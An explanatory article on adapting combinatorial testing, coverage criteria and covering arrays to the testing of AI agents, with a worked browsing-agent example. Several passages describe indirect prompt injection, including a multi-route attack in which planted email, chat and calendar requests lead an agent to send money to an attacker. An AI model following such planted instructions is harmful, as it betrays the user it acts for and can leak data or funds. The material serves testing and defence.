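# Combinatorial testing, path coverage and model-based testing as methods for testing AI agents

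## What an agent test must cover, and why it cannot cover everything

Combinatorial testing, path coverage and model-based testing are methods for choosing a manageable set of tests for a system that nobody can test completely. Software engineers developed them for ordinary programs, which usually have too many settings, inputs and routes through their code to test them all. *Chapter 4* of SWEBOK (Software Engineering Body of Knowledge), the profession's reference guide, defines testing as checking a program on a finite set of cases chosen from a usually infinite domain. AI agents, which browse websites, send email and edit files on a user's behalf, are even harder to test completely, and during 2026 several research groups have tried to apply the older methods to them.

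### Agents, harnesses and trajectories

An agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing actions over many steps. The model only produces text, and the ordinary program code around it is called the harness. At each step, the harness passes the model its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, reads the model's output, carries out the action it names, and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the harness stops the run. A tool is any function that the harness lets the model call in this way, such as a web search or a command that sends an email.

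Harnesses can be large programs. The harness of OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent, has more than 196,000 lines of code, according to *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together, so a test result applies to a particular pairing of the two. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) divides the agent into four parts: its prompt, its tools, its language model and the logic that controls its steps. A change to any of these can change what the agent does.

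The trajectory is the recorded sequence of actions and results in one run, and it often includes the reasoning the model wrote. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that runs last for dozens or hundreds of steps, and that those in which an agent repairs a reported problem in a software project often exceed 40. It argues that many failures are visible only in the trajectory. For example, an agent might email the user's card number to a stranger before buying the right ticket. That is a serious failure, but a test that checks only the ticket would miss it.

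### An example agent and its two explosions

Suppose a browsing agent runs errands on websites, and its testers have found eight things they can set before a run starts. Each of these is called a factor, and its options are called values.

| Factor | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | current, new | 2 |
| Approval mode | user approves every action, only purchases and messages, or nothing | 3 |
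| Site type | shop, forum, travel booking site, company intranet | 4 |
| Task type | find information, fill in a form, make a purchase, reply to a message | 4 |
| Where text written by strangers reaches the agent | page body, comment, inbound email, downloaded file | 4 |
| Memory of earlier runs | on, off | 2 |
| Email tool | on, off | 2 |
| File tool | on, off | 2 |

The table includes text written by strangers because it may contain instructions. A language model receives both web pages and the user's request as text, so an agent can follow a sentence planted in a comment as though the user had written it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that checking the format of incoming content does not establish that it is safe for an agent to read.

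A configuration assigns one value to each factor. The example has 2 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 3,072 configurations, including any that cannot occur. Whether that is too many to test depends on the price of a run. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a frontier model costs $5 to $15, so running all 3,072 once would cost about $15,000 to $46,000. Simpler runs cost far less. The 7,605 runs in the same report's experiments cost $227 in total, or about three cents each.

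One run per configuration is not enough, because an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next in the same configuration. Bhardwaj calculates that a tester needs roughly 100 runs per scenario to detect a fall of ten percentage points in the success rate with conventional statistical confidence. Testing every configuration of the browsing agent that many times would take 307,200 runs and cost $1.5 million to $4.6 million at the frontier prices. Adding one on/off switch would double the number of configurations, and adding ten would raise it above three million.

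The number of possible action sequences grows much faster. Suppose the agent has 12 kinds of action: open an address, click, type, scroll, go back, search, read an email, send an email, read a file, write a file, save a note to memory, and ask the user a question. If it runs for up to 20 steps, a full-length run can follow any of 12^20 sequences, or about 3.8 × 10^21. Computers that completed a billion runs per second would need about 120,000 years to try them all. Switching off email, files and memory leaves seven kinds of action, but still about 8 × 10^16 sequences.

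These figures are rough. They include many sequences that would never happen in practice, such as twenty emails in a row. They also miss many distinct sequences, because clicking any of a page's fifty links counts as one action, and typing any text counts as another.

Testers of ordinary software cope with such numbers by sorting inputs into classes that they expect the software to handle alike, then testing one member of each. Richard and colleagues doubt that this works as well for agents. In their example, a military planning system proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. Both proposals reassign a unit, so a tester who sorts by form would put them in the same class and might test only the harmless one. The proposals differ in their place in a larger course of events,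 and the number of possible courses grows rapidly with the length of the task.

### Faults, failures and ways to judge a test

In everyday speech, a bug is both the mistake in a program and the trouble it causes. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard vocabulary, which separates the two. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may or may not reach the outside. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service.

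Suppose the browsing agent's harness cuts off every email after 2,000 words. This fault is dormant while emails are shorter than that. A longer email activates it, and the model works from an incomplete message. This error has no effect if only a signature is missing, but it causes a failure if the travel date is missing and the agent books the wrong day.

An engineer can find and correct a fault in the harness. When the model misreads a clear instruction, there is no faulty line of code to correct, and a tester can often identify only the circumstances that make the failure more frequent. For agents, the definition also depends heavily on what "supposed" means.

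A test also needs a way to decide whether a run passed, called a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. An oracle can be a few lines of code, a second language model or a person. One that checks only the agent's closing message can easily pass a failed run. In an example from Anthropic, the agent says it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the database contains a reservation. Oracles can also be too strict. In the test suite τ2-bench, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result.

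Engineers use an oracle to judge a single run and a coverage criterion to judge a whole set of tests. A coverage criterion is a rule that lists what the tests must exercise. Branch coverage requires the tests to take every outcome of every decision in a program, and path coverage requires them to take every complete route from the program's entry to its exit. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, distinguishes two uses for such a rule. Testers can use it to decide when to stop, or to measure the share of the listed items that the tests have exercised, on a scale from 0 to 1.

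Neither use establishes how much confidence a high score justifies. In the 1970s John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart looked for a criterion under which any program that passed adequate tests would be free of errors, and they set two requirements for it. Researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion can satisfy both. Every criterion used in practice since then is an approximation, and Zhu and colleagues concede that the exact relationship between any particular criterion and a program's correctness remains unclear. Agent testers have not yet agreed even on an approximation. Huo and colleagues find that there is no widely accepted standard and that individual projects judge for themselves which trajectories to sample or what failure rate to tolerate.

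The mutation score is another measure of test quality. Engineers deliberately plant faults in a program and count how many the tests detect. Each fault is a small change to the code, such as replacing an "and" with an "or", and each altered copy of the program is called a mutant. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, define the score as the number of mutants detected divided by the number whose behaviour differs from the original's.

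The browsing agent's harness might have a rule that stops an action if it is a purchase *and* the user has not approved it. If "and" were changed to "or", the harness would also stop approved purchases and all other unapproved actions. A test that attempts an unapproved purchase would miss this change because both versions stop the purchase, yet the rule would still count as covered. Only a test with an approved purchase, or with some other unapproved action, would reveal it.

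Such gaps are common in real agents. Xiong and colleagues planted faults in the harness code that handles the model's output in ten open-source agents. The developers' tests detected 33.6% of them on average. About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that tests ran without registering any change.

### What the tester sets and what the tester can only observe

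Barr and colleagues describe testing in terms of stimuli and observations. Stimuli include configuration settings and the contents of a database, while an observation is anything about the system's behaviour that a tester can discern. The browsing agent's factors are therefore stimuli, and its actions are observations. A tester can set up any of the 3,072 configurations exactly, but cannot make the agent search, open the third result, read the comments and then send an email without turning the test into a different one. The tester can instead write a task that makes this sequence likely, run it, and read the trajectory to see whether it happened.

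Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) measured how often attempts to provoke a particular action fail in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*. They took ten multi-agent systems in which each agent has its own permitted tools, and listed every permitted use of a tool by an agent and every handover from one agent to another. For each item they generated a written request meant to bring it about, and revised the request a limited number of times if it failed. The requests produced 54 of the 75 permitted tool uses and 36 of the 48 handovers. More attempts might have raised these numbers, but no number of attempts guarantees a particular action.

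Testers only partly control some factors. A tester can plant hostile text in a comment, but the agent may finish its task without scrolling that far. The run then counts as covering that configuration, even though it doesn't test how the agent handles hostile comments. Richard and colleagues note that testers can limit the scenario and the available tools, but have less control over what an agent takes in once it starts fetching material for itself. This also makes it harder to compare configurations. If the agent visits different pages when the approval mode changes, a difference in the results can't be attributed to the approval mode alone.

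Testers can dictate the actions only by replacing the model with a script. All ten projects in the study by Xiong and colleagues use stand-ins for the model in their tests. Kimi Code, which has the highest mutation score of the ten, uses scripted stand-ins that reproduce whole sequences of interaction. Such a test is repeatable, runs the harness through exactly the sequence the tester chose, and avoids paying for a model. It doesn't show whether the real model would ever produce that sequence, or what it would do next.

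### Three families of method

Combinatorial testing replaces the full list of configurations with a covering array, a much shorter table in which every combination of a few values still appears. It aims to find faults that occur only when several settings are combined. An early landmark was the AETG system, which David Cohen, Siddhartha Dalal, Michael Fredman and Gardner Patton described in 1997. Two papers on test generation, *SeqTG* (2026) and *Testuary* (2026), still cite it.

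Branch and path coverage belong to structural testing, which measures how much of a program's structure a set of tests has exercised. The idea dates back at least to a 1963 article by Joan Miller and Clifford Maloney. A tester who applies these measures to an agent's trajectories learns which routes the agent took only after the runs are over.

Model-based testing derives tests from an explicit description of a system's states and the transitions between them. The "model" here is a diagram or table, not a language model. Tsun Chow published an early method of this kind for software in 1978. Pezzè and Young (2007) give the example of a communication protocol, where the tests must exercise every transition. A tester can usually trigger a protocol's next transition by sending the right message, but has to find a task that will lead an agent to its next transition.

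## Listing the factors and building a covering array

Combinatorial testing begins with a list of factors and their settings, because the tests built from it can't include a setting that isn't listed. The tester then rules out combinations that cannot occur and uses a program to arrange the rest into a short table of runs, called a covering array. The tester can also use the list to measure how many combinations an existing set of tests includes.

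### Choosing factors and values

Two methods from ordinary software testing can help a tester list the factors. In the category-partition method, which Thomas Ostrand and Marc Balcer published in 1988, a tester takes one function at a time, lists the inputs and surrounding conditions that could affect it, divides each into choices, and notes which choices cannot go together. The classification-tree method, which Matthias Grochtmann and Klaus Grimm published in 1993, arranges the same kind of information in a tree, so a tester can subdivide one value without changing the others. In the browsing agent's tree, the value "shop" might branch into large marketplaces and small independent shops.

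The values of a factor must not overlap, and together they should include every case that matters. For a continuous quantity such as length, IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* recommends dividing the range into equivalence classes, which are groups of similar inputs. The browsing agent's harness cuts off emails after 2,000 words, so the values for email length could be "up to 2,000 words" and "more than 2,000 words". A careful tester would use emails of exactly 2,000 and 2,001 words, because programmers often make mistakes at boundaries.

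Neither method determines which factors belong on the list, and newcomers tend to include too many. Good sources of factors for an agent are the harness's settings, the list of tools, logs of real tasks and reports of past failures. A language model can draft the list. *Combinatorial Test Design Model Creation Using Large Language Models* found that models easily supply the needed factors and values in common testing scenarios. Someone who knows the system still has to add unusual factors, such as an odd setting in one harness.

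How a tester divides a factor also limits which failures the tests can reveal. In the browsing agent's table, text written by strangers arrives by only one route per run. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, attacked agents in more than 50 simulated environments and found them particularly vulnerable to attacks that combine several routes. In one such attack, an email asks for a change of emergency contact, a chat message asks the agent to send the emergency contact a deposit, and a calendar note asks it to work through the to-do list. Each request looks harmless alone, but an agent that follows all three sends money to the attacker.

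No row based on the browsing agent's table could contain such an attack. Replacing the single factor with four on/off factors, one for each route, would allow it. This would raise the number of configurations from 3,072 to 12,288, but a covering array would not grow in proportion.

### Why the classes are less reliable for language models

In ordinary software, testers can use the code to justify an equivalence class. If a harness only compares an email's length with 2,000, all shorter emails take the same path through that part of the program, so a tester needs to try only one of them there. Classes such as "shop site" or "polite request" lack this justification because a language model's output can depend on any word on the page. Two shops that look interchangeable to a tester may therefore lead the agent to different actions.

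In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (2025), Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues tested whether the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, which should not matter, affects the answer a model chooses. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo questions from eight subjects, then repeated each question with its four options in six other orders. A question failed if any reordering changed the answer that the model chose. In marketing, the model answered 88% of the original questions correctly, yet 21% failed. The failure rate was 50% in philosophy and 98% in algebra.

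These percentages don't carry over to current agents, because GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old and was answering questions rather than acting. They probably also overstate the effect of order, since the model sometimes gave different answers to the same question in the same order. But a tester who treated all 24 orders as one class and tried only one would have missed any effect of order.

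For web agents, a comparable change is to the page layout. *StressWeb* (2026) changes the text size on web pages, rotates and shifts elements, and adds hidden or decoy elements, all at adjustable strength. A human customer would usually still recognise the shop. *StressWeb* was designed out of concern that such irregularities, which are common on real websites, can disrupt agents that rely on clean, template-like pages.

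The type of site also seems to affect how often attacks succeed, so it is worth keeping as a factor. Chen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often in email, messaging and calendar environments than in payment, shopping and travel-booking ones. The attacks were tailored to each environment, though, so the type of site may not explain the whole difference.

Testers can partly compensate for unreliable classes by using several members of each. Any pairwise array for the browsing agent pairs "shop" with all four task types, so "shop" appears in at least four rows. Testers can use a different shop in each of these rows without adding runs. If layout is a concern, they can add it as a factor with the values "clean" and "altered". Neither step makes "shop" a true equivalence class, so a passing run is still evidence about one shop.

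### Ruling out impossible combinations

Some of the browsing agent's 3,072 configurations cannot occur. Text cannot arrive by inbound email when the email tool is off, or in a downloaded file when the file tool is off. Testers write such rules as constraints. These two each remove 384 configurations, leaving 2,304.

The rules remove far fewer small combinations. Multiplying the numbers of values for every two factors and adding the products gives 228 pairs of values. Only two of these are impossible, inbound email with the email tool off and a downloaded file with the file tool off, which leaves 226. The eight factors also have 1,272 triples. Each impossible pair can combine with any of the 17 values of the other six factors, so 34 triples are impossible and 1,238 remain.

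A constraint can also remove configurations without removing any pair. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. The only constraint forbids a local network when Linux runs Internet Explorer. It removes two of the 36 configurations, but every pair remains possible, and nine rows are enough to cover all the pairs.

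Constraints can also imply other constraints that nobody wrote down. If saving attachments requires the email tool, and the email tool requires a login, then saving attachments requires a login. A generator that missed this would keep trying to cover the impossible pair of saving attachments without a login.

For agents, a missing constraint can easily go unnoticed. Suppose a run is meant to deliver hostile text by email, but the email tool is off. The text never arrives, but the harness may report no error, so the agent passes and the tester counts the pair as covered. Constraints can also exclude too much. Purchases on forums are uncommon, but some forums have classified advertisements, and a constraint against the combination would leave it untested.

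### What a covering array is

A covering array, written CA(N; t, k, v), is a table of N rows and k columns. Each row is a test, and each column is a factor with v values. For any t columns, every combination of values appears in at least one row. The number t is the array's strength. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses CAN(t, k, v) for the smallest N for which such an array exists. When factors have different numbers of values, as in the browsing agent's table, a list of those numbers replaces v. When there are constraints, the array needs to cover only the combinations they allow.

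A small example is CA(4; 2, 3, 2), a pairwise array for three two-valued factors. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), in *Combinatorial Software Testing*, print it for a choice of operating system, processor and internet protocol. With three of the browsing agent's switches, it looks like this:

| Run | Memory | Email tool | File tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
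| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Reading down the rows two columns at a time shows which pairs of settings the array covers. Memory and the email tool give off/off, off/on, on/off and on/on. Memory and the file tool give off/off, off/on, on/on and on/off. The email tool and the file tool give off/off, on/on, off/on and on/off. All twelve pairs appear exactly once. Three rows would not be enough, because any two factors have four combinations and each row contains only one of them.

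The array includes only four of the eight possible triples. One of the missing triples has all three switches on, which may be how most people use the agent. An easy way to include it is to swap "on" and "off" throughout the last column, which turns run 4 into that configuration. Serra and colleagues prove that swapping the two values throughout a column leaves an unconstrained pairwise array complete. The swap may not be safe if a constraint treats the two values differently.

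### How the number of rows grows

The factors with the most values set a minimum number of rows for a covering array. Site type and task type have four values each, which makes 16 pairs. Each row can contain only one of these pairs, so any pairwise array for the browsing agent needs at least 16 rows. The route by which strangers' text arrives also has four values. Together the three factors make 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 triples, so an array that covers all triples needs at least 64 rows. The smallest possible arrays may be larger than these minimums.

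At Bhardwaj's frontier prices, running each row once would cost $80 to $240 for 16 rows and $320 to $960 for 64 rows, compared with at least $15,000 to run all the configurations.

If every factor has v values, the array needs at least v^t rows. The number of factors, k, has a much weaker effect. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the number of rows as proportional to v^t × log k. Choosing rows at random shows where the logarithm comes from. A given combination of t values appears in a random row with probability 1/v^t, so N random rows all miss it with probability (1 − 1/v^t)^N, or roughly e^(−N/v^t). There are C(k, t) × v^t such combinations, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the k factors. Once N exceeds about v^t × ln(C(k, t) × v^t), the expected number of missing combinations falls below one, so at least one table of that size must contain them all.

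C(k, t) is never larger than k^t, so its logarithm is at most t × ln k. Each doubling of the number of factors therefore adds at most a fixed number of rows to this estimate. If the browsing agent had ten more on/off switches, the minimums would stay at 16 and 64, and the array would grow slowly. Splitting the text route into four on/off factors would lower the minimum for triples to 4 × 4 × 3 = 48.

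Good generators need far fewer rows than the formula from the random argument gives. For 20 factors with ten values each, the formula gives nearly 1,000 rows, but *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that 180 of the 10^20 possible configurations are enough to cover all pairs. Because extra values add many more rows than extra factors do, NIST advises testers to keep the number of values per factor below about ten, but sees no problem with hundreds of factors. It has produced test sets for more than 2,000 factors.

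The minimum number of rows needed to cover every pair of settings among k on/off factors is the smallest N for which C(N − 1, N/2) is at least k, with N/2 rounded up. Six rows are enough for ten factors, and 14 rows for as many as 1,716. For even N, Serra and colleagues describe a simple construction in which each column has equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and no two columns are identical or differ in every row.

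To see why this works, suppose that two columns never had a 1 on the left beside a 0 on the right. Every 1 on the left would then have a 1 beside it, and because both columns have the same number of 1s, they would be identical. If no row had two 1s, each column would have a 1 exactly where the other had a 0. The same reasoning applies to the other two cases, a 0 beside a 1 and two 0s.

Covering arrays of higher strength need more rows. *Combinatorial Software Testing* prints an array that covers all triples of ten switches in 13 rows, compared with six rows for all pairs and 1,024 for every configuration.

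### Building an array one column at a time

For most mixtures of factors, no formula gives the smallest array, so programs search for a small one. Many use a greedy method, which makes the best-looking choice at each step and never revises it. The AETG system of 1997 builds an array row by row, drafting several candidates for each row and keeping the one that covers the most new combinations. IPOG, the algorithm behind NIST's ACTS tool, builds the array column by column.

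Four of the browsing agent's factors are enough to show how IPOG works: the route by which strangers' text reaches the agent, the email tool, the file tool and memory. Together they have 32 configurations, and the two constraints allow 24 of them.

IPOG starts with every allowed pair of values for the first two factors. There are seven, because inbound email cannot go with a disabled email tool. These pairs become the first seven rows.

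Next, it adds a column for the file tool and works down the rows, choosing the value that covers the most new pairs. In row 1 (page body, email tool on), the two values tie at two new pairs each, and it picks "on". In row 2 (page body, email tool off), "off" covers two new pairs and "on" only one, so it picks "off". The two rows for comments get "off" and "on" by the same rule. The row for inbound email is another tie and gets "on". The two rows for downloaded files must have the file tool on.

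One pair is still missing: inbound email with the file tool off. IPOG adds an eighth row for it, and the constraint requires the email tool to be on there. It then adds the memory column in the same way, which gives this array:

| Row | Route of strangers' text | Email tool | File tool | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | page body | on | on | on |
| 2 | page body | off | off | off |
| 3 | comment | on | off | on |
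| 4 | comment | off | on | off |
| 5 | inbound email | on | on | off |
| 6 | downloaded file | on | on | off |
| 7 | downloaded file | off | on | on |
| 8 | inbound email | on | off | on |

Eight rows is the minimum, because each of the four routes must appear once with memory on and once with it off. The algorithm reached this minimum because of how it broke a tie in row 6, where either value of memory would have covered one new pair. If it had chosen "on", one pair would have remained uncovered after eight rows, and the array would have needed a ninth. Programs that break ties differently can therefore produce arrays of different sizes from the same list of factors.

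### Constraints, mixed strength and current tools

The generator must either respect the constraints while it builds the array, as in the IPOG example, or repair the rows afterwards. Building the array without constraints and then deleting the impossible rows can lose coverage. In the full example with eight factors, each row contains 28 pairs. If a row combines inbound email with a disabled email tool, only one of its pairs is impossible, but deleting the row could remove the only appearance of some of the other 27.

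Constraints also make it harder to find the smallest array. For pairs of on/off factors, the problem goes from having a simple formula to being NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Serra and colleagues present an exact method based on integer programming, and a faster one that often finds the smallest array too. Both methods are for pairs of on/off factors, so they don't directly cover the browsing agent, which has factors with three and four values. A tester of agents can usually accept a few unnecessary rows, unless each row needs hundreds of expensive runs.

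An array can also have mixed strength, covering some groups of factors more thoroughly than others. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) calls this "variable strength" and lists it as a subject of current research. Testers of the browsing agent might want to cover every pair of values across all factors, but every triple of values for approval mode, task type and text route, because a planted instruction is most dangerous when the agent can buy things without asking. The array would then need at least 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 rows, compared with at least 64 to cover the triples for all factors.

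Testers rarely need to program any of this. NIST's *Downloadable tools* (2024) offers ACTS free in a basic version and an advanced version that supports constraints. Qin and colleagues also list PICT, from Microsoft, and CASA, which uses simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse array on the way to a better one. For agents, the harder work is choosing the factors and making sure each run has the values in its row.

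### Covering designs for prompts and model settings

Researchers have used these designs on language models since at least 2023. Garn, Kampel and Leithner treated each word of a sentence as a factor and its synonyms as values. They generated pairwise sets of sentences from a question-answering benchmark and ran them on two models, T5 and LLaMA. SBA Research's Austrian project *KomMKonLLM* aimed to turn such tests into open-source software for checking whether a model answers consistently when the phrasing changes. Perko and colleagues used pairwise designs to vary medical prompts.

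*Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a program that summarises code. The factors include the wording of the prompt, whether the input included the programmers' comments, and settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. One constraint concerns greedy generation, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, so temperature may have no effect.

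The factors had about 200,000 combinations, and a pairwise plan needed 12. Ackerman and colleagues suggest judging about 30 summaries per combination, at five minutes each. The plan would therefore take 30 hours, compared with 500,000 hours for every combination. Comparing the plan's 12 results directly can identify only the best of those 12, but the researchers propose fitting a statistical model to the scores to predict the others.

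Some designs look like covering arrays but serve a different purpose. *TCARD* (2026) describes an experiment with 15 optional parts of a prompt, such as a role for the model or an instruction to check its work. Each prompt includes exactly three parts, and the experiment tries 21 of the 455 possible prompts. The design is nearly balanced, which helps to estimate the effect of each part, but a tester who used such a design to look for interaction faults would leave at least 42 of the 105 pairs of parts untried. Each prompt includes three pairs, so 21 prompts cover at most 63. Covering all 105 would take at least 35 prompts.

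*Pimp My LLM* (2026) uses two pairwise methods to sample a language model's text-generation settings and compares them with random sampling. These studies all vary the text or settings of a model that answers questions or produces text, but none varies the websites, tools and approval modes of an agent that acts over many steps.

### Measuring the combinations that existing tests cover

Many teams already have tests and don't want to start again. They can write each existing test as a row of factor values and count the combinations that appear. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, give a small example with four two-valued factors. Here it is with labels from the browsing agent:

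| Test | Memory | Email tool | File tool | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | current |
| 2 | off | on | on | current |
| 3 | on | off | off | new |
| 4 | off | on | on | new |

The four factors form six pairs, each with four combinations of values, for a total of 24 combinations. The tests cover 19 of them, so total pairwise coverage is 79%. Simple coverage is a stricter measure that counts only the pairs of factors for which all four combinations appear. Only two of the six pairs qualify, email tool with model version and file tool with model version, so simple coverage is 33%. A coverage figure is ambiguous if the report doesn't name the measure used.

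The list of missing pairs is more useful than the percentage. No test has memory on together with the email tool, the file tool or the current model, and no test has just one of the two tools on. Two more tests, both with memory on, would cover all five missing pairs. One would use the current model with only the email tool on, and the other would have only the file tool on. A new array would need five tests, so keeping the old ones means running three fewer new tests.

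Engineers often test agents by starting from a default configuration and changing one setting at a time, which is called base-choice testing. For the browsing agent, this takes 16 runs, one for the default and one for each of the 15 other values. If the default has both tools on and strangers' text in the page body, these runs cover 133 of the 226 possible pairs, or 59%. No run combines two non-default values. For example, if the default is a shop where the user approves every action, no run tests the agent on a forum without approval.

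Kuhn and colleagues cite a study of five programs with 128 planted faults, in which base-choice testing still found as many faults as AETG's pairwise arrays while using fewer tests. They note that it covers 75% of pairs when every factor has two values. The share is lower when factors have more values, as the browsing agent's do.

A large number of tests doesn't guarantee good coverage either. NIST researchers developed these measures to examine tests for spacecraft software. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, describe a set of 7,489 tests for a system with 82 variables, 75 of which had two values. Engineers had designed the tests to check normal operation, faults and performance, without combinations in mind. The tests fully covered 82% of the pairs of variables. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) gives the total coverage of this and other sets of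 tests:

| Existing tests for | Pairs | Triples | 4-way | 5-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft control | 94.0% | 83.1% | 66.8% | 53.6% |
| Spacecraft component control | 96.2% | 91.7% | 81.9% | 65.8% |
| Aircraft system | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 69.7% |
| Train control | 83% | 55% | 32% | 18% |
| Data analytics (six entries) | 12–65% | 1–39% | not given | not given |

The spacecraft system has about 14,800 pairs of values, so 94% coverage leaves nearly 900 pairs that none of the 7,489 tests tried. Some of these may be impossible on a real spacecraft. If every pair is possible, the random-row argument guarantees that an array of fewer than 350 rows could cover them all. The other tests were still useful because they checked much besides combinations, but the number of tests is a poor measure of coverage.

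Constraints affect these percentages. Qin and colleagues divide only by the number of valid combinations. If a tester divided by all 228 of the browsing agent's pairs, a complete set of tests would score 99.1%, and someone might waste time looking for the last two pairs, which the constraints rule out.

Qin and colleagues also studied 295,624 sets of tests for eight open-source projects and found that this kind of coverage is a valid predictor of how many faults a set finds. All of the projects were ordinary software, such as the text-search program grep, so the result doesn't establish that coverage predicts failures in agents. Measuring coverage can also take a lot of computing time, which across these projects rose about 27-fold from pairs to triples and another 24-fold from triples to 4-way combinations.

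### Measuring an agent benchmark

An agent benchmark can be measured in the same way, with each task as a row. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues has 6,682 tasks in 14 domains, including 3,876 attacks. The attacker is either a malicious user or a third party who plants instructions without the user's involvement in the environment, a tool description, or a skill (a package of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work). Because one attack can use several routes, each route should be a separate on/off factor.

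This gives five factors: the domain with 14 values, the type of attacker with two, and three switches for the routes. Their values form 136 pairs and 368 triples. The only constraint is that an attack on an innocent user needs at least one route, which leaves 210 of the 224 configurations. The benchmark averages about 18 attacks for each of these. As with the spacecraft, a tester cannot tell from the average whether some combinations have hundreds of attacks and others none, and has to label the tasks and count them to find out.

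The harness and the model are factors too, and gaps in covering them are easy to overlook if a benchmark pairs each harness with only a few models. Chen and colleagues found that planted instructions generally succeeded more often in skills and tools than in the environment. But attacks through tools succeeded much less often against the OpenClaw harness than against the harnesses from Google and OpenAI. A tester who tried tool attacks only on OpenClaw would underestimate the danger to the other harnesses.

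Finally, these labels describe what the tester planned, but an agent may never reach the planted text. Testers can therefore calculate coverage twice, once from all runs' labels and once using only the runs whose trajectories show that the text reached the model. If the second figure is much lower, changing the tasks so that the agent encounters the text will help more than adding rows.

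## Choosing how many factors to combine

A pairwise array includes every pair of settings but only some triples, so it can miss a failure that needs three settings at once. For the browsing agent, covering every triple would raise the minimum number of rows from 16 to 64. Whether the extra rows are worth running depends on how many factors real failures involve. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, nobody had studied this beyond two factors before 1999.

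### How many factors past failures needed

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) count the conditions that must hold together to cause a failure. If a microwave oven fails when its power is set to "high" and its timer to 20 minutes, the count is two, and a pairwise array that includes those values would expose the failure.

The paper brings together counts of the conditions needed to trigger failures in several kinds of software. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices in the United States over 15 years, only 109 had records detailed enough for a count. Tests of all pairs of conditions could have detected 97% of those 109 flaws. The other three flaws needed three or four conditions. In bug reports for early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70%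 of the failures, and none needed more than six.

The third set consists of 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) reports that 67% of these failures needed only one condition to trigger them, 93% needed at most two, and 98% at most three. A complete set of pairwise tests could therefore have missed about 23 of the 329 failures, and tests of all triples about seven.

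One or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. NIST calls this the interaction rule. Kacker and Kuhn (2016), in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, add that nobody has reported a failure that needs more than six. If every failure in a system needs at most t factors, an array of strength t will trigger them all, just as running every configuration would. NIST therefore recommends covering all 4-way to 6-way combinations, though it says this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

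Severe failures can have simple triggers. The warship USS Yorktown lost its whole network after someone entered a zero in a database field and the software tried to divide by it. In the data from Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, failures in medical devices were easier to trigger than failures in development projects. The researchers had expected faults that survive into finished products to need rarer combinations than those found during development.

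### What the counts leave out

The 233 recalls with too little detail to use may include a larger share of complicated failures than the other 109, because simple failures are easier to describe. Only about 106 of the 342 recalls, or 31%, are known to have needed at most two conditions.

The counts also rely on people's reading of reports. Some browser and server reports listed several conditions without making clear which ones mattered. The analysts counted all the doubtful ones, so the true maximum may be lower than six. Counts can also be too low, because someone who always works with the same settings may not think to mention one that the failure depends on.

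The 2004 paper concludes that testing all combinations up to the right size is equivalent to exhaustive testing only "if software behavior is not dependent on complex event sequences" and if each variable has few possible values. Agents meet neither condition, because what an agent does next depends on everything it has done and read so far, and the text on a web page has too many possible values to list.

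Kacker and Kuhn explain the rule with a model based on the branch conditions in a program's code and the share of combinations that testers have already tried. This explanation suits a harness, where a typical decision checks one or two things, such as whether an action is a purchase and whether the user has approved it. A language model has no such written conditions, and it computes each word from everything in its context. Its failures may still depend on only a few factors, but the explanation gives no reason to expect that.

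Pairwise tests can miss many faults even in ordinary code. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker tested a module with 12 inputs from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Researchers at Siemens had prepared 41 versions of it with planted faults, most of them a single small change, such as ">" in place of ">=". Pairwise tests detected 53% of the faults, and it took 5-way combinations to detect them all. This result is more direct than the counts from reports, because it comes from running the tests.

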